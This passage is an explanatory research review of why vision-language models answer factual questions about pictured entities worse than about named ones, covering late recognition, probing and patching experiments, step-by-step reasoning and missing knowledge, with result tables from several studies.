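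Weakening the hallucination pathway reduced false "yes" answers by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. Fewer false "yes" answers should on their own raise accuracy, so where accuracy did not rise, the models must also have lost some correct answers, perhaps because they said "yes" less often. The same change reduced errors about relations between objects but not errors about attributes such as colour. A correction for invented objects may therefore not stop a model from calling a red light green.

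## Can an object be recognised too late to be of use?

To say where a pictured actor was born, a model has to recognise the actor and then recall the birthplace from its training. Researchers call this a two-hop problem. A model can manage each step separately and still fail when it has to do both. One explanation is that it recognises the actor only after the layers that retrieve facts have run.

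### Why the order of the layers matters

If the question is "Where was Tom Cruise born?", the name is in the input before the first layer. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) builds on research into how text-only models recall such facts. According to that research, early-layer MLPs respond to the tokens of a name by adding facts about the person to the residual stream, and later layers pass the relevant fact to the answer position.

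A photograph doesn't give the actor's name, so the model has to identify the actor from the image. Suppose a model with 32 layers does not form a clear representation of the actor until layer 18. By then, the early MLPs that would have added the birthplace have already processed vectors that did not clearly identify the actor, and the computation does not return to those layers. Such an error would fit the readout account, because the model encodes the actor's identity but cannot make full use of it.

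### Pictured and named entities

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, built PopVQA, a set of 15,395 images of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos, with at least two factual questions for each. They first asked each model to name the subject and kept only the images it recognised. They then asked the factual questions, giving the model either the picture or the name. The table shows accuracy in percent.

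| Model | Pictured | Named |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 27.6 | 45.3 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B (CLIP encoder) | 21.6 | 37.8 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B (SigLIP encoder) | 20.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 53.4 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 43.3 | 47.6 |

A common mistake on questions about a celebrity's spouse or parent was to give the celebrity's own name, as if the model had completed only the first step.

Venhoff and colleagues compared 14 vision-language models with language models that received the entity's name, again using only entities that the vision-language model had identified. Eleven of the 14 did worse with pictures than the language models did with names. They compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with the text-only model it was built from, so some of its gap may come from facts lost during multimodal training. Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the same model with both pictures and names.

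The difficulty extends beyond stored facts to simple arithmetic. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, tested seven older models, including GPT-4V, only on questions that each model had answered correctly when given both the picture and the name. Accuracy averaged 84.7% with the name alone and 42.05% with the picture alone. Selecting questions this way favours the name-only version, but the gap was even wider for sums such as "the digit in the image + 17". The models got 98.66% right when the question stated the digit and 31.28% when they had to take it from the picture, although they had identified the digit correctly when asked.

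### When identity becomes available

Venhoff and colleagues added noise to the tokens of either the name or the image, then used gradients to estimate how much each attention and MLP layer contributed to the change in the output. In the text-only models, the early layers mattered at the name's tokens, and the middle to late layers mattered at the last token. Three LLaVA models used only the middle to late layers at the last token when they worked from a picture. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or no accuracy with pictures, used the early layers as well.

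Probes gave a similar result. The researchers trained one at each layer on the average state of the question's tokens to identify which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed. Accuracy was poor until the middle or late layers in the LLaVA models, but high at every layer in Gemma and Qwen. Because the probes used the question's tokens, they show when the object's identity reached those tokens, which may be after the visual tokens first encoded it.

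The researchers tested causation with 100 questions per LLaVA model, all of which the model had answered wrongly and its text-only counterpart correctly. They copied the text model's early MLP outputs for the name into the LLaVA model's early layers. This corrected 35% of the errors on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions.

This is good evidence that the LLaVA models lacked something the early layers normally supply. It is weaker evidence about timing, because the inserted outputs may have contained the missing fact itself. The researchers also chose the position they estimated would most favour the text model's answer. That answer was always correct, so some of the advantage over random positions comes from this choice.

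Cohen and colleagues tested timing more directly. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to name the subject of one picture, and at a chosen layer replaced the states of its visual tokens with those from another picture. When they made the swap by the middle of the network, the model nearly always named the second subject. The answer changed to the first subject when the swap came at about layer 20 of 32, within the range where Vankadaru and DuTell found visual evidence reaching the answer position. In the two LLaVA-MORE models, the change came at about layers 17 and 24. The question's tokens may have received some information earlier, but the information they received in these later layers decided the answer.

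### Problems with a simple timing explanation

A model can use information about an object late even when that information was available early. In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues froze the visual tokens at their initial states through layer 20, so that the language model could read but not refine them. The LLaVA-MORE model with a SigLIP encoder still named almost half of the entities it had recognised before, and the one with CLIP named more than 30%. For these entities, the encoder and connector had already supplied enough information to identify them.

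If late recognition causes the recall failures, the accuracy gap between names and pictures should be smaller for entities that a model can recognise from early states. The gap was larger for these entities, at 18.2 percentage points against 15.4 for the rest in the CLIP version, and 18.3 against 17.0 in the SigLIP version. However, the model also knew more about the early-recognised entities. Their accuracy with pictures was 59% of their accuracy with names in the CLIP version, against 55% for the rest, and the figures for SigLIP were 56% and 50%, so early recognition helped a little at best.

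In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tried to correct the timing by copying visual tokens' states from late layers back into early ones. Across five tasks and three models, this closed about a third of the gap between pictures and text. But on factual recall, where it should clearly help if timing is the problem, accuracy rose by only 0.3 to 2.4 points. They suggest that more of the entity's identification may need to happen at the question's tokens.

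The format of the visual tokens may also matter. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared visual tokens with the states that words produce inside a language model when they occur in sentences. On average, 68% of visual tokens had a nearby word that described the image, compared with 24% under the logit lens. Even at the input, visual tokens most resembled the middle-layer states of words, from around layers 8 to 16. An early MLP that responds to names in their initial form might therefore not respond to a visual token that already identifies the actor. The paper did not test whether this mismatch affects the models' answers.

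Models also have trouble combining two steps when there is no image. *ImplicitHop (2026)* tested three large language models on questions that required two facts, both of which the models knew. Without written reasoning, they answered only 37% to 64% of the questions correctly. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough (2026)* cites earlier studies in which a model retrieved the intermediate entity but its higher layers often failed to use it. The failure with images may be partly a case of this more general weakness.

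### Writing the name first

A model can avoid the problem by naming what is in the image before it answers. Once it has written "Tom Cruise", the name is part of the input for the next word and passes through every layer, starting with the first. Venhoff and colleagues repeated their test but prompted the models to reason step by step. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the models.

| Model | Pictured, direct | Named, direct | Pictured, with reasoning | Named, with reasoning |
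|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19 | 30 | 18 | 35 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 28 | 44 | 37 | 45 |
| Pixtral-12B | 36 | 41 | 48 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 30 | 43 | 35 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 46 | 41 |

Reasoning halved the gap for LLaVA-1.5-13B and removed it for Pixtral-12B, but did not help LLaVA-1.5-7B. Reasoning must also do more than make up for late recognition, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points, more than either LLaVA model, although the probes had found the object's identity in that model's earliest layers.

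### A tree of tests

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, sorted answers by the step at which a model failed. They tested Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on 4,863 PopVQA questions and 2,116 iNaturalist questions about plants and animals. These counts exclude every question that any of the models could answer from a blank white image.

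For each picture, a model first had to say whether it showed the correct entity, and then whether it showed each of three random alternatives of the same type, such as other insects. A model passed if it said "yes" to the first question and "no" to the other three. A model that guessed would pass 1 time in 16.

If the model passed, they asked it the factual question, and if it answered wrongly, they asked again with the entity's name in the question and the picture still in view. The table shows each outcome as a percentage of all questions, with the range across the four models.

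| Outcome | PopVQA | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Entity not recognised | 9.2–22.7 | 6.4–26.4 |
| Right only once the question names the entity | 14.4–21.0 | 13.0–21.3 |
| Wrong even when the question names the entity | 36.8–37.7 | 50.7–63.8 |
| Right from the picture | at most 34.9 | at most 20.8 |

The second row shows two-hop failures. No model got more than 34.9% of PopVQA answers right, so each got at least 65.1% wrong. Two-hop failures therefore made up at most about a third of any model's errors on PopVQA (21.0 / 65.1), and at most about 27% on iNaturalist.

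Even this row may include failures of resolution. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues warn that a model can pass the recognition test even though it encodes the entity too coarsely to answer the factual question. In one of their examples, the model confirmed that an insect was a pale tussock moth, which lives in Europe and Asia, but said it was native to the east coast of North America. A model can reject a random beetle or grasshopper by seeing only that the insect is a pale, furry moth, but that is not enough to tell it from a similar American species. Naming the moth in the question would supply the missing detail, so the original error would look like a failure to recall a known fact.

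Some answers may also have become right by luck on the second attempt. Asking the original question twice would show how often this happens.

### Which internal states predict the failure

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues also trained probes to predict these outcomes before the model started answering. They scored the probes by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a probe finds more of the target cases with fewer false alarms. The table shows average scores over the four models, multiplied by 100, next to the scores for random predictions.

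| What the probe predicts | Best internal state | Score | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises the entity | Last image token | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Whether added blur and noise prevented recognition | Last image token | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Whether the answer will be right, after recognition | Last eight prompt tokens | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Whether naming the entity would correct the error | Last eight prompt tokens | 53.5 | 49.8 |

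The last image token poorly predicted whether the answer would be right (36.0), as expected, because it comes before the question and cannot attend to it. The high score for blur and noise applies only to images that the researchers had degraded themselves.

The result in the last row, for telling two kinds of failure apart, is barely better than chance. Ashok and colleagues' probes identified failures to link a picture to facts the model had learned with more than 92% accuracy, but they were separating those failures from successes. It may be possible to tell from a model's state that no answer is forming, but not whether the model has learned the fact.

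### Recognition in reasoning models

Models that reason at length before they answer seem to fail mostly at the first step, identifying the pictured entity. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, tested four such models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer, on ViQuAE, another set of factual questions about pictured entities. In 76.3% of the errors, the model named the wrong entity in its reasoning. When the researchers replaced the picture with the correct name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly.

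Recognition plays a much larger role here than in the tree of tests. One likely reason is that these models had to produce the name themselves, which is harder than confirming it. Written reasoning may also have removed many of the two-hop failures.

Min and colleagues selected questions where a model named the entity correctly in one to seven of eight attempts. The picture and its visual tokens were the same each time, so unless the successes were lucky guesses, the tokens held enough information and the failed attempts went wrong during the reasoning. Inserting a distinctive visible detail into a failed attempt, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting, raised accuracy by 13.3 points, while inserting a general description of the picture raised it by 2.1. However, the details came from another model that had the answer, so they may have added evidence that the visual tokens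 lacked.

### Facts the model does not know

The largest group of errors in the tree of tests comes from missing knowledge, which neither the resolution account nor the readout account explains. A model that has never learned where a moth lives can encode the species perfectly, pass that information to the answer position in time and still be wrong. Sharper visual tokens or better use of them would not help, because neither the picture nor the model contains the answer. Fixing these errors requires supplying the fact, through further training or by looking it up.

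A wrong answer to the named question does not prove that the model lacks the fact, since different wording might bring it out. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore treat the label as a description of behaviour. Still, anyone counting readout failures needs to ask the named question. A probe might find the moth's species in the visual tokens, but if the model cannot answer even when given the name, its error is not evidence that it failed to use the visual information. Veikherman and colleagues' estimate largely avoids this problem because questions about colour, material and shape need no outside fact.

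How often knowledge is missing depends heavily on the questions. In *GraphSeer*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-27B for facts about pictured entities from two large databases, such as a footballer's team. The model named the entity 35% of the time for one database and 47% for the other, but gave a listed answer from the photograph only 6% and 11% of the time. Including the name in the question raised these figures to just 8% and 14%, so even perfect recognition would have left most of the questions unanswered.
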